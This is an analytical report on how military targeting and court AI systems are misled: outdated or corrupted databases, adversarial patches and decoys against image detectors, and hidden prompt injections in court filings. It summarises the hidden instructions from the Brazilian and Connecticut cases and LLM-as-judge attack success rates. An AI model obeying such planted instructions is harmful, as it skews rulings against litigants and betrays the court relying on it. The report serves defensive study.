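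The legal outcome is also uncertain. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security considered a war crimes prosecution unlikely on the facts then known, because it would require proof of intent and knowledge, and thought dereliction of duty under US military law was a more realistic charge. That view assumed that nobody had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. The warnings CNN reported make the failure to verify look worse, but they were about the age of the whole list, which is weaker evidence of intent than a warning about a school would be.

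### Deliberate corruption of a database

An adversary who wanted the same result could insert a false entry, alter a true one, or stop a correction from arriving. Minab shows how much damage blocking a correction could do. The correct information already existed inside the US government, but the strike went ahead because it never reached the database the strike relied on.

The case gives little evidence of how hard such an attack would be. The authoritative target database is a classified military system, so an outsider would probably need an insider's help or a serious intrusion. There is also no public evidence that a state has corrupted a targeting database to cause an attack on civilians.

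Probasco and Bresnick (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that militaries' growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. Russia is also adopting decision support systems, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Probasco and Bresnick expect consequences for civilian users of data as well.

Company address lists and public maps were once of little military interest. If software uses these records to decide what a building is, an enemy has a reason to falsify them, and every ambulance service or delivery firm that uses the same records gets the false version too. Retraining the model would not help because this attack, unlike data poisoning, does not damage the model.

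### False tips before AI

Informants have long given armed forces false information. In December 2001, American aircraft bombed a convoy in eastern Afghanistan that was carrying tribal elders to Hamid Karzai's inauguration, killing dozens of people. Survivors and local leaders said a rival warlord had told the Americans that the travellers were Taliban or al-Qaeda. US officials maintained that the convoy was a legitimate target.

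The Azizabad raid in August 2008 killed more people and led to a better-known dispute. US and Afghan forces went to the village, in western Afghanistan, to find a Taliban commander, and aircraft bombed houses during the fighting. The United Nations and the Afghan government counted about 90 civilian dead, most of them children. A US military inquiry counted 33 and defended the intelligence behind the raid. Afghan officials said that a local rival had supplied false information, and an Afghan court later sentenced a man to death for doing so. If that account is right, someone deliberately used a false tip to cause the attack, but the US inquiry did not accept that explanation.

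In both cases, the alleged liar needed only a listener who knew too little about the area to doubt the story. Misidentification often kills civilians even when nobody lies. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

Software could make a false tip more or less dangerous. It could check an informant's claims against their past record, or show that five tips came from members of one family. But if an officer enters the tip into a database as fact, later users will see a suspected Taliban house without knowing that the tip came from a neighbour who wanted the land.

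### Abuse of Interpol notices

States have misused shared police records in a similar way. Interpol, the international police organisation, circulates red notices, which ask police worldwide to find a person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. Its constitution forbids involvement in political matters, but it relies on member states for the facts, and some have used notices to pursue dissidents and refugees.

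Deleting a false record does not reverse what officials have already done because of it. Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, had refugee status in Australia when Thai police arrested him at Bangkok airport in November 2018 on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol's rules barred a notice against a refugee at the request of the country he had fled. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months while Bahrain sought his extradition. Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, on a Chinese red notice in July 2021. Interpol withdrew that notice the next month, but he spent more than three years in detention.

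In each of these cases, a government with the right to add records to a shared system deliberately abused it, harming one person. The same kind of abuse can harm many people at once. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey reported passports belonging to people it accused of supporting the plot as lost or stolen, and Interpol passed the reports to border posts around the world. Some travellers found out only when an officer stopped them. None of this required AI, but software that scores travellers or drafts detention orders would add to the danger if it treated an Interpol entry as an established fact instead of one government's accusation.

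### Safeguards for records and their costs

Records used in strike lists and detention orders should have an expiry date, after which they can't be used until someone checks them again. The platform used before the Minab strike reportedly issued warnings that commanders bypassed. An expired record therefore has to block the next step unless a senior officer signs a written exception.

The date should also show when someone last looked at the site itself, rather than the file. Staff reviewed the Minab building's entry several times without correcting it, so a "last reviewed" date might have made a false record look reliable. The record for a runway can have a longer expiry period than the record for a building whose use could change within months.

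Rechecking records takes analysts' time. Suppose each check takes half an hour and 100 analysts each work ten hours a day. They could recheck 1,000 targets, about as many as the United States and Israel hit in the first 24 hours, in half a day. If each check took five hours, they would need five days. These working times are invented, but they suggest that rechecking a list before a planned war is feasible. It is much harder once the war has started and hundreds of new targets are being added. Expiry dates also don't protect against an adversary who plants a new record.

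Each fact in a file should be labeled with the office that supplied it, the date and the underlying evidence, and the software should keep those details when it merges records. A commander could then see that a naval facility's "confirmed" status depends on one code from before 2016. Investigators who find one false entry could also trace the other entries from the same source.

Old databases may not show where each record came from, so staff would have to reconstruct the origin or mark it as unknown. Intelligence agencies also have good reason to hide informants' identities. A code number for each informant would let users see that two reports came from the same person without revealing who it was. The origin log also needs protection, since an insider who can edit a record may be able to edit its history.

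A second report adds evidence only if it has a different origin, so that one report could be wrong without the other. In coverage of Minab, Common Dreams and The New Arab both reported that commanders had ignored warnings, but both were repeating CNN, so together they give a reader only CNN's three anonymous sources.

An independent check makes a large difference over thousands of targets. Suppose each of 13,000 targets rests on one record, and 1 percent of those records, or 130, are false. An independent check that catches nine in ten would leave 13 false records, while a check against a second database copied from the first would leave all 130.

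Some real targets will appear in only one source, and a commander who follows the rule will have to wait or let them go. An enemy with enough resources can also plant two matching stories. The rule still makes that enemy do more work, with more chances to make a mistake that an analyst might notice.

**No-strike lists** name hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites that forces must not attack without special authority. Albergotti's military sources said reviewers would have removed the Minab site from the target list if they had known it was a school. But a no-strike list can be as outdated as a target list, and it works only if the people firing can see it. The Kunduz hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew that attacked it did not have the list.

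A no-strike list also records where many vulnerable people gather, so an adversary who obtains it could use it to choose targets. During the Syrian war, the United Nations gave the warring parties the coordinates of hospitals to protect them, and some of those hospitals were later attacked. An adversary who can edit the list could delete a school or add a barracks. Deleting a school could get civilians killed, so deletions should require stricter approval than additions, even though some military sites will gain protection they should not have.

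For fixed targets, software can compare a recent image with the one used for the original record and send any difference to an analyst. This should happen for every fixed target, whether or not a reviewer is suspicious. New fences, entrances and a painted sports field are large changes that a comparison would have had a good chance of finding. These checks take satellite time, cloud cover can delay them, and harmless building work would cause many false alarms. Images also can't show who is inside a building, and an enemy can alter what the camera records.

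### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM has adopted some of these measures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven since February. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Staff also follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases by itself, so an error it flags for one headquarters may still be there when another headquarters uses them.

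That limit is sensible, because software that can rewrite the master record could spread a false correction everywhere. The military needs a fast channel for sending an analyst's correction to the database and to everyone who has used the old entry. The analyst in 2019 apparently had no such channel.

CENTCOM has also added more open-source intelligence, or information from public sources. These sources might well have revealed the school in Minab. But anyone can edit some public maps or invent a business listing, so using them also gives adversaries another way to plant false information. One answer is to let public information stop a strike but never justify one. An enemy could then protect a barracks by listing it as a school until an analyst checked, but that would do far less harm than bombing a school because of a false listing.

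*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, faults the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would shorten the time a corrupted source stays in use, but it would also give an enemy a reason to fake a massacre to halt operations. A narrower pause would reduce that incentive. After Minab, for instance, CENTCOM could have suspended strikes on targets with equally old records and continued striking those it had recently verified.

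Whoever approves a system can test these safeguards before the system goes into service. In an exercise with no weapons attached, testers would add false records to a copy of the database and count how many reach the final list. The test should include a record that lists a school as the base it used to be, with the correction stored in a separate system.

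## Checking what cameras and other sensors report

Comparing an old target record with a new image helps only if the image shows what is really there and the software interprets it correctly.

### From an image to a label and a score

A recognition model receives an image as a grid of numbers. Layers of calculation pick out edges, then shapes, then combinations of shapes that went with labels such as "truck" or "launcher" in the training examples. Each label comes with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The software drops labels that score below a chosen threshold and shows the user the rest. Users can treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked that on similar images.

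An attacker only has to move the score across the threshold. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) added decals to vehicles in simulated aerial images. In examples where the attack worked, scores of 0.57 to 0.90 fell to between 0.42 and 0.49, so the software no longer reported a vehicle even though the scores still indicated considerable evidence of one.

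An adversarial pattern changes the score through details that a person would ignore or take for decoration. A decoy is cruder and looks like a launcher, so a high score is reasonable for that image, and a human analyst may well make the same mistake.

A false position signal changes the information that the software combines with the image, without altering the image itself. Many ships broadcast their name, type and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). Reifschneider (2026) points out in *When appearance and motion disagree* that crews enter the name and type by hand, that a vessel can choose not to broadcast, and that earlier studies have documented falsified reports. If a targeting system merges AIS with radar, a false report could cause it to label a ferry as a warship.

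*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses synthetic pictures that show HIMARS rocket launchers at chosen locations, which could mislead an opponent without a physical dummy.

### Hidden weapons and false targets

Most research on these attacks concerns a model's failure to detect military objects. Mass harm is more likely to come from false alarms, in which the model classifies a civilian person, vehicle or building as a target.

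Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines an adversary who hands out patterned bags at a village market to make a defensive gun turret fire on the people carrying them. The adversary gains from the outrage, which may force the turret's owner to retire the whole fleet. Other adversaries may not care who gets hit as long as it isn't their own troops. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes Britain only wanted to divert the bombs from their intended targets.

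The best-known laboratory example of a false alarm is also old. In 2017, MIT researchers 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 percent confidence, even when they turned it around. In the more recent physical experiments described below, researchers mainly tried to hide things rather than cause false alarms.

Researchers may have neglected false alarms partly because they are harder to produce. Forcing a model to give one particular wrong label takes more control than causing just any error. Reifschneider tested 420 configurations of patterned patches on images of hostile boats. The patches hid a boat in up to 29 percent of attempts but never made the detector label it as harmless. The experiment did not test whether patches could make a harmless boat look hostile to the detector. Other researchers are working on ways to cause specific errors in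 digital images. *GeoThreat* (2026), for example, attacks models that interpret satellite pictures.

Disguising weapons as civilian objects can also endanger civilians indirectly. Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage for explosive craft in the Red Sea. Each successful attack of this kind gives defenders another reason to fire on real fishing boats.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

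Suppose a model scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. That gives 19 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 16 percent of the alarms are right. Most of the alarms are false because launchers make up such a small share of the vehicles, which is known as a low base rate.

| Situation | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right |
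|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| An adversary doubles the false-alarm rate to 2% | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| An adversary hides half the launchers the model would have found | about 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Operators lower the threshold to find those launchers again, and the false-alarm rate rises to 3% | 19 | 299 | 6% |

Doubling the false alarms and hiding half the launchers produce the same percentage, so an officer who watches only that figure can't tell the two attacks apart. But the extra false alarms give reviewers another hundred innocent vehicles to check, with about half as much time for each. The last row shows that a successful hiding attack can also endanger civilians if the owner responds by setting the system to flag vehicles on weaker evidence.

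A vendor's test can hide how often a model will raise false alarms in use. On a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 99 percent of the same model's alarms would be right. Whoever approves the system should ask how many false alarms it raises in a day of ordinary civilian traffic.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Decoys are already common in war. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones fitted with a lens that makes them look like armed Shaheds on radar. According to media reports, they make up half of the drones in swarms launched at Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* (Defense Express, December 2026) reports that Russian forces leave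 dummy weapons in plain view near real equipment that is much better hidden.

Russian crews have also painted vehicles in bold stripes. Chapple writes in *Zebra Trucks* that the stripes could hide a vehicle from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only for a short time.

All of these are deliberate deceptions aimed at enemy forces, and they are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, says he has proposed the effect on automated classifiers but not observed it. The danger to civilians depends mostly on where a decoy stands, because a strike on a dummy launcher next to an apartment block could kill the residents, while a strike on one in an empty field wastes a missile.

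### What China's military publishes

China's military treats an opponent's AI as a target. In the Defense One article *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) describe how its troops learn to change the way vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors as part of "counter-AI warfare". The article draws on the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, which recommends attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

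Attacks on data include corrupting examples and using coatings and emitters to imitate another vehicle's radar profile, heat profile or engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to confuse a system or send it on fruitless searches. Forces would strike data centres or flood the area with electromagnetic noise to exhaust computing power.

In one exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired on the decoys and gave away its own positions. It had lost more than half of its fire units by the time exercise control stopped the exercise. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills. PLA Daily has warned commanders against depending too much on their own AI, and recommends that they practise overruling its bad advice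 in training.

Doctrine and a staged exercise are good evidence of what a military intends and trains for, but poor evidence that its methods would work against American systems. Although the published aim is to make enemy AI pursue nonexistent targets, not kill civilians, an AI pursuing such targets near a town would still endanger the people there.

The United States is moving in a similar direction. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) urges Washington to invest in deceiving Chinese sensors. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for the Army's uncrewed platforms.

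### Recent experiments with adversarial patterns

Early experiments used printed patches that a person held or wore to avoid detection. Researchers later fooled infrared detectors with a board of small light bulbs and with clothing made from insulating material, according to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026).

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patches on or around three real cars and recorded 7,351 frames from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which is widely used but fairly old.

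In digital images, patches around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence score by 86 percent on average. Outdoors, patches on the roof worked better. They cut the average score by 66 to 80 percent on a side street, but by only 25 percent in one car park test. These figures don't show how often the detector missed a car entirely. In the digital images, a random pattern on the roof cut the score by 29 percent, so part of the effect came from simply covering the roof.

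Shrestha and colleagues had less success. They photographed two die-cast miniature vehicles with and without printed decals. The decal never hid the vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the range of scaled heights they were studying. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 percent, so the result doesn't rule out the 12.1 percent they found in simulation. In the simulation, success against one AI model fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres.

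Attack tests described as "physical" often use toy-sized vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model, lower than in its simulations. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars in its real-world tests. Such models can reproduce viewing angles, but not haze, vibration or the surface of a dirty truck.

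Work on other sensors is at an earlier stage. For *AdvDyn* (2026), researchers built a panel of 24 cells that changes its infrared pattern electrically so it can adapt to its surroundings. *SAIPAS* (2025) covers synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from reflected radar pulses. Four reflectors fooled a recognition model 69.1 percent of the time, but only in simulation and with an attacker who had full knowledge of the model.

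### RAND's finding and its limits

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether such attacks would be practical in war. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

The researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches, and assumed the attacker knew everything about the three detection models. The patches cut detection to nearly zero in digital tests, but in the real footage they stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer pick out the pattern. At realistic distances, a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work.

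The RAND team also calculated that a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames would still leave a moving vehicle exposed about once every 3.3 seconds of video. That is probably too optimistic for the defender, because neighbouring frames look alike and a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next. The gaps between detections could therefore be much longer.

Simpler methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones, or better. A sophisticated adversarial attack on software that identifies speakers in intercepted calls reduced its accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. In simulated radar images, reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's average precision from 57 to 32 percent, but retraining the detector brought it back to 56 percent.

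Woo and Lee's patches had large effects at 40 metres and sometimes at 60, which suggests that RAND's height limit isn't fixed. That matters for small drones that fly low, but neither experiment gives much reason to worry about a roof sticker seen from a reconnaissance aircraft several kilometres up.

RAND's conclusion does not cover decoys or false alarms, which the team left for future work. Some of the obstacles it found are smaller for an attacker who wants a false alarm. A hidden vehicle has to stay hidden in almost every frame, but a false target may need only one convincing detection if the software raises an alarm on a single frame. The pattern's size is also less of a problem on a house, which has a large roof and doesn't move. The person who reviews the alarm may still catch a pattern that fools only the model, so a decoy that also fools people is the more serious threat.

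### Defences and how they fail

**Combining sensors** makes an adversarial pattern much harder to use. A printed patch doesn't affect radar. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that patterns made for ordinary cameras don't carry over directly to infrared ones, which record heat instead of reflected light.

In the launcher example, suppose a second sensor independently confirms 90 percent of the real launchers but only 10 percent of the false alarms. About 17 launchers and 10 other vehicles would remain, so 63 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. If an adversary then adds 100 decoys that fool both sensors, only about 13 percent would be right. China's doctrine of imitating a vehicle's radar, heat and visual profile together targets this weakness.

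Errors can also come from how the software combines sensor data. RAND examined the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Two of the car's three sensor systems had failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have been wrong. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping an object's history even when its classification changes.

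Reifschneider uses movement to detect disguised boats that the camera misidentifies. The check compares the type of boat the camera reports with the boat's speed and its closing speed, which is how quickly it approaches the port. In simulated attacks by boats disguised as recreational craft, the closing-speed check flagged 94 to 95 percent of those that headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots. A boat that turns towards the port at the last moment may leave only a minute's warning. One that stays slow enough can avoid the check, but it then needs about 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles.

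This method, combined with a speed check, wrongly flags 4.9 percent of harmless traffic and 12.3 percent of recreational boats. A port with 200 recreational boats a day would therefore get about 25 false alarms a day from those boats. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the response is to send out a patrol boat, but not if it is to fire a weapon.

**Robust training** is meant to make the model itself harder to fool. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) blacked out the backgrounds of training images and placed random patches on the cars so that the model learned to rely on more of each car's features. The model kept its confidence above 0.90 on normal images and scored up to 0.32 higher under attack than models with earlier defences. Tests with printed patches also showed a gain.

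Earlier defences often made the model worse at ordinary recognition, in one case reducing its precision by 36 percent, or stopped working once attackers learned about them and designed patches to defeat them. Wang and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who knew how it worked, but only against attempts to hide a car. Getting better at finding partly covered cars does not necessarily make a model better at rejecting fake ones.

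**Test programmes** can find such weaknesses before an enemy does. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began GARD to develop defences against deception and public tools for testing them. In 2025 it followed with SABER, which is meant to build teams that attack battlefield AI under realistic conditions. Singer and Graham see GARD as one of the foundations for an American response to China's doctrine, but they want regular adversarial testing instead of one-off demonstrations, with real and fake targets in every major exercise.

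A test reveals only the weaknesses testers look for, and a retrained model may have new ones. An approving officer should therefore ask whether the testers tried to make civilian vehicles and buildings look hostile, whether they used decoys as well as patterns, and which version of the model they tested.

### Who is responsible when a deceived weapon hits civilians

No treaty deals specifically with deceiving an enemy's AI. Under the general law of armed conflict, decoys, camouflage and false signals are normally lawful ruses. The side that fires normally counts as the attacker, and it must still meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution even if a trick sends its weapon to the wrong place.

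The Oslo Manual of 2020, a non-binding guide by legal experts, shifts the attacker's duties from the weapon's owner to the adversary if the adversary chooses what the weapon will hit, or intends it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If the adversary merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the manual appears to leave those duties with the owner. Kwik would shift them in that case too, because an owner often can't detect the manipulation until the weapon has gone wrong.

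Both approaches would hold an adversary responsible for marking a school so that enemy drones attack it, which could be a war crime. They differ when someone makes a pattern that causes drones to waste missiles in a crowded town, but only wants to protect tanks. Kwik would require that person to weigh the likely civilian deaths first. If an adversary corrupts training data and this causes errors months later, Kwik thinks the harm will often be too remote for the adversary to count as the attacker. A backdoor is different because the adversary chooses when to trigger it.

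Kwik's rule protects civilians better because it makes someone who can foresee the harm responsible for weighing it. But it is one scholar's proposal, and it depends on proving what an adversary knew. Under the rule, the owner must still monitor the system, make it resilient to foreseeable attacks and step in when it endangers civilians.

Kwik writes mainly about systems that can use force themselves. With a decision support system, a person approves the strike, so the owner has another chance to notice the deception and less excuse for missing it. The person's role may also affect whether the deception breaks the rule against perfidy, which forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection. In Kwik's view, only a human can be deceived in the sense the rule requires. Soldiers who trick software into labelling them as Red Cross staff might not break the rule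 if no person is involved, but the case against them is stronger if an operator believes the label and calls off a strike.

Usually only the system's owner can work out afterwards what went wrong, so it should keep the original sensor data, the label and score, the threshold and the model version for every strike. Without these records, investigators may be unable to tell deliberate deception from an ordinary mistake.

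## Handling documents that carry hidden instructions for the AI

Unlike cameras and radar, language models take instructions in ordinary words, so anyone who writes a document that a model will read can try to control it. This is called prompt injection, and courts have already caught people attempting it.

### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

When a clerk asks a language model to summarise a petition, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the petition into one text, and the model generates its answer from all of it. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an alert from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, explains that no barrier separates the operator's instructions from the content. Developers can mark where the petition begins and ends and train the model not to follow instructions inside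 it. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that a sentence written like an instruction will change the summary.

The clerk may never see that sentence, because a PDF can hold text that doesn't show on the page. Software that extracts the text collects white letters on a white background along with the rest. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), guidance from Brazil's National Council of Justice, lists other hiding places, including file metadata, comments and the reference collections that some models search for background. An instruction hidden in a shared reference collection could affect every case that draws on it, whereas one in a petition normally affects a single case.

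Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes a 2025 warning from Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that invisible instructions could bias a summary or nudge a system that sorts cases. The effect may be hard to spot, because a summary that leaves out the defendant's best argument can still look neutral.

### The Parauapebas petition

Court filings contain the best-documented deliberate attacks on legal decision systems. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, Brazil, fined two lawyers R$84,200 for hiding white text in a petition. The fine was about 10 percent of the claim, which Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* values at R$842,500.87. The judge still granted part of the claim.

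Galileu, the labour courts' AI assistant, found the hidden text while processing the petition. AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026) reproduces a statement from TRT4, the court that developed the tool. According to the statement, Galileu alerted the user and excluded the text from its processing, but did not suggest what to do about the lawyers. The judge examined the text before ruling. TRT4 has an obvious interest in presenting its tool favourably, and one detection does not show how many hidden instructions Galileu misses.

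The lawyers may have been trying to influence the defence lawyer's AI rather than the judge's. Their text told the AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, and contesting a petition is the defendant's job. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, reports that the two lawyers disagreed with the fine and said they had meant to protect their client "from AI itself".

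An attack on the defendant's software could still have damaged the ruling, because a weak defence leaves the judge with a one-sided file and the court's own filters can't add arguments the defendant never made.

Galileu reportedly detected a second attempt in Salvador, Bahia, in July 2026. According to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*, a lawyer hid a prompt in a document to influence Galileu. The court fined the lawyer, and an investigation into breaches of legal and ethical duties followed. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so this case is much less firmly established than the one in Parauapebas.

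### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In Connecticut, a judge found the hidden text without any software. The plaintiff was representing himself in a lawsuit that alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion asking again for a default ruling that the court had refused. Judge Walter Spader was reading the file on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space in two documents.

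The space contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model that reviewed the filing to agree with it and work towards reversing the earlier refusal. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, confirmed this by downloading the documents and finding the text. The target could have been the court's software or the defence's, since Harris Beach Murtha notes that opposing lawyers now routinely put incoming documents through AI.

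On 31 July Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. The plaintiff kept hiding messages, including "hi :) i hope yo ucant see me" on the morning of the hearing. He said he had hidden the original instruction to audit whether AI was reading his filings, and the later messages as a joke.

He gave Koebler a fuller version of the audit argument, saying that the instruction would reveal an AI review system if the court had one and do nothing otherwise. But a request to include some harmless, unusual word would have revealed it just as well. Spader did not believe the explanation. According to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), the judge pointed out that the plaintiff could have raised the court's use of AI in plain, visible words.

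Spader does not use AI to review filings, so the text affected no ruling. He penalized the attempt anyway, comparing it to a private communication with the court that the other side can't answer. The plaintiff may continue his case but must now file everything on paper. The judge found no American decision on the point, so he cited the Parauapebas ruling, which he had read in a translation by Google's Gemini.

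### Why the known cases say little about success

Everyone in these cases got caught. A hidden instruction that works unnoticed produces an ordinary-looking ruling, so the case never appears in a list of attacks. The public cases therefore show that people are willing to try this and need little skill to do so, but not how often it works.

Detection can also take a long time. Tavares describes a petition that a lawyer filed against a bank in São Paulo in 2025. White text in the petition asked any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief. The court found the text only in May 2026, with the help of AI tools. In Ibirité, in the state of Minas Gerais, the bank's lawyers, rather than the court, discovered an instruction in a 20-page appeal that told a chatbot to slant any summary towards the claimant.

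Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), one of the country's highest courts, opened an internal inquiry in May. By November, it had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026). That is too many to attribute to a few eccentrics, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many filings the court searched.

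A court could learn much more by scanning every filing since it began using AI and publishing both numbers. It could then check how often the outcome matched the hidden request. Some of those parties would have won anyway, so the court would need to compare their results with those in similar cases without hidden text.

### Experiments on language models as judges

Laboratory tests can measure success directly because researchers know which documents they tampered with. Most of this work concerns an "LLM as a judge", which means a language model that grades or compares pieces of text, usually answers from other models. It does not mean a model that decides lawsuits.

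*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested five models on 50 examples from each of four tasks: predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, judging responses to searches, comparing models on a standard set of questions, and reviewing computer code. An attack counted as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

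| Model | Plain command | Command disguised to suit the document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 57.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 60.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 38.5% |

An automated search for better wording raised the highest success rate to 73.8 percent, against the smaller Gemma model. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted better than the small models, but a plain command still worked on them about three times in ten. Both are now several generations old, so these figures are not an estimate for the tools courts use today.

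In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) asked two small models to choose the better of two answers. Adding a plain instruction to one answer changed about 5 percent of verdicts in its favour. Random text of the same length changed 1 to 2 percent, and text that the researchers had optimised against the model changed 31 to 32 percent.

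The optimisation needed access to the probabilities behind the model's output, which a litigant is unlikely to have for a court's system. An attacker might get around this by preparing the text on a freely available model. Maloyan and Namiot found that between 50.5 and 62.6 percent of attacks also worked on a different model.

The setting matters as well as the wording. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between scoring one text alone and comparing two. Raina and colleagues, cited by Maloyan and Namiot, found that models are significantly easier to manipulate when they score one text alone. The gap between the 5 percent above and the much higher rates in the table is not clear evidence of this effect, because those experiments used different models and tasks, and some of the tasks in the table were also comparisons.

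This finding is a reason for a court to ask a model to compare what the claim and the defence say about a particular dispute, rather than to judge how strong the claim is. Either party can still attack the comparison by planting an instruction. The comparison is also less useful to a benefits agency, where often only the claimant has submitted anything.

There is much less evidence on legal documents and current models. Lawyers have run informal tests, and Techdirt reports that some models quickly pointed out the hidden text while others did not. These results are enough to reject a vendor's assurance that "modern models" have solved the problem, but not to establish a success rate. Whoever approves a system needs a test of that exact tool on realistic filings. CNJ recommends including files with tiny type, invisible layers and misleading images, and warns that very short tests can create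 a false sense of security.

### How a trick for one lawsuit could reach hundreds of people

Mass harm becomes possible when one business or law firm files thousands of similar claims. The São Paulo law firm told Tavares that it was still trying to find out where the hidden text in its documents came from, because so many people help produce them. In a firm like that, one altered template could end up in many cases.

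Suppose a debt collector files 10,000 claims that it ought to lose, all containing the same hidden instruction. If the instruction changes the draft ruling in 5 percent of them and judges catch half of those errors, 250 people are wrongly ordered to pay. At 30 percent, the number is 1,500. The number of claims and the judges' catch rate are invented, and the 5 and 30 percent figures come from tests on small models, so this is an illustration of scale rather than a forecast. The attack would be most dangerous where defendants rarely have lawyers, because the other side would be unlikely to inspect the file.

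### Text that an enemy can write

Armies that use language models to summarise intercepted messages, captured files or social media are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because their enemy may have written the text and hidden instructions in it. There is no public evidence that anyone has used prompt injection against a military intelligence or targeting system, although an army that discovered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

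A hidden instruction could do more damage than a false report. A post that falsely places soldiers in a school adds one claim, which an analyst can check against other sources. An instruction inside the post might lead the model to leave out a report that contradicts the post, or to describe a rumour as confirmed. The analyst would then see agreement between sources that disagree. A rule requiring two independent sources won't help if the analyst relies on the model's summary to count them.

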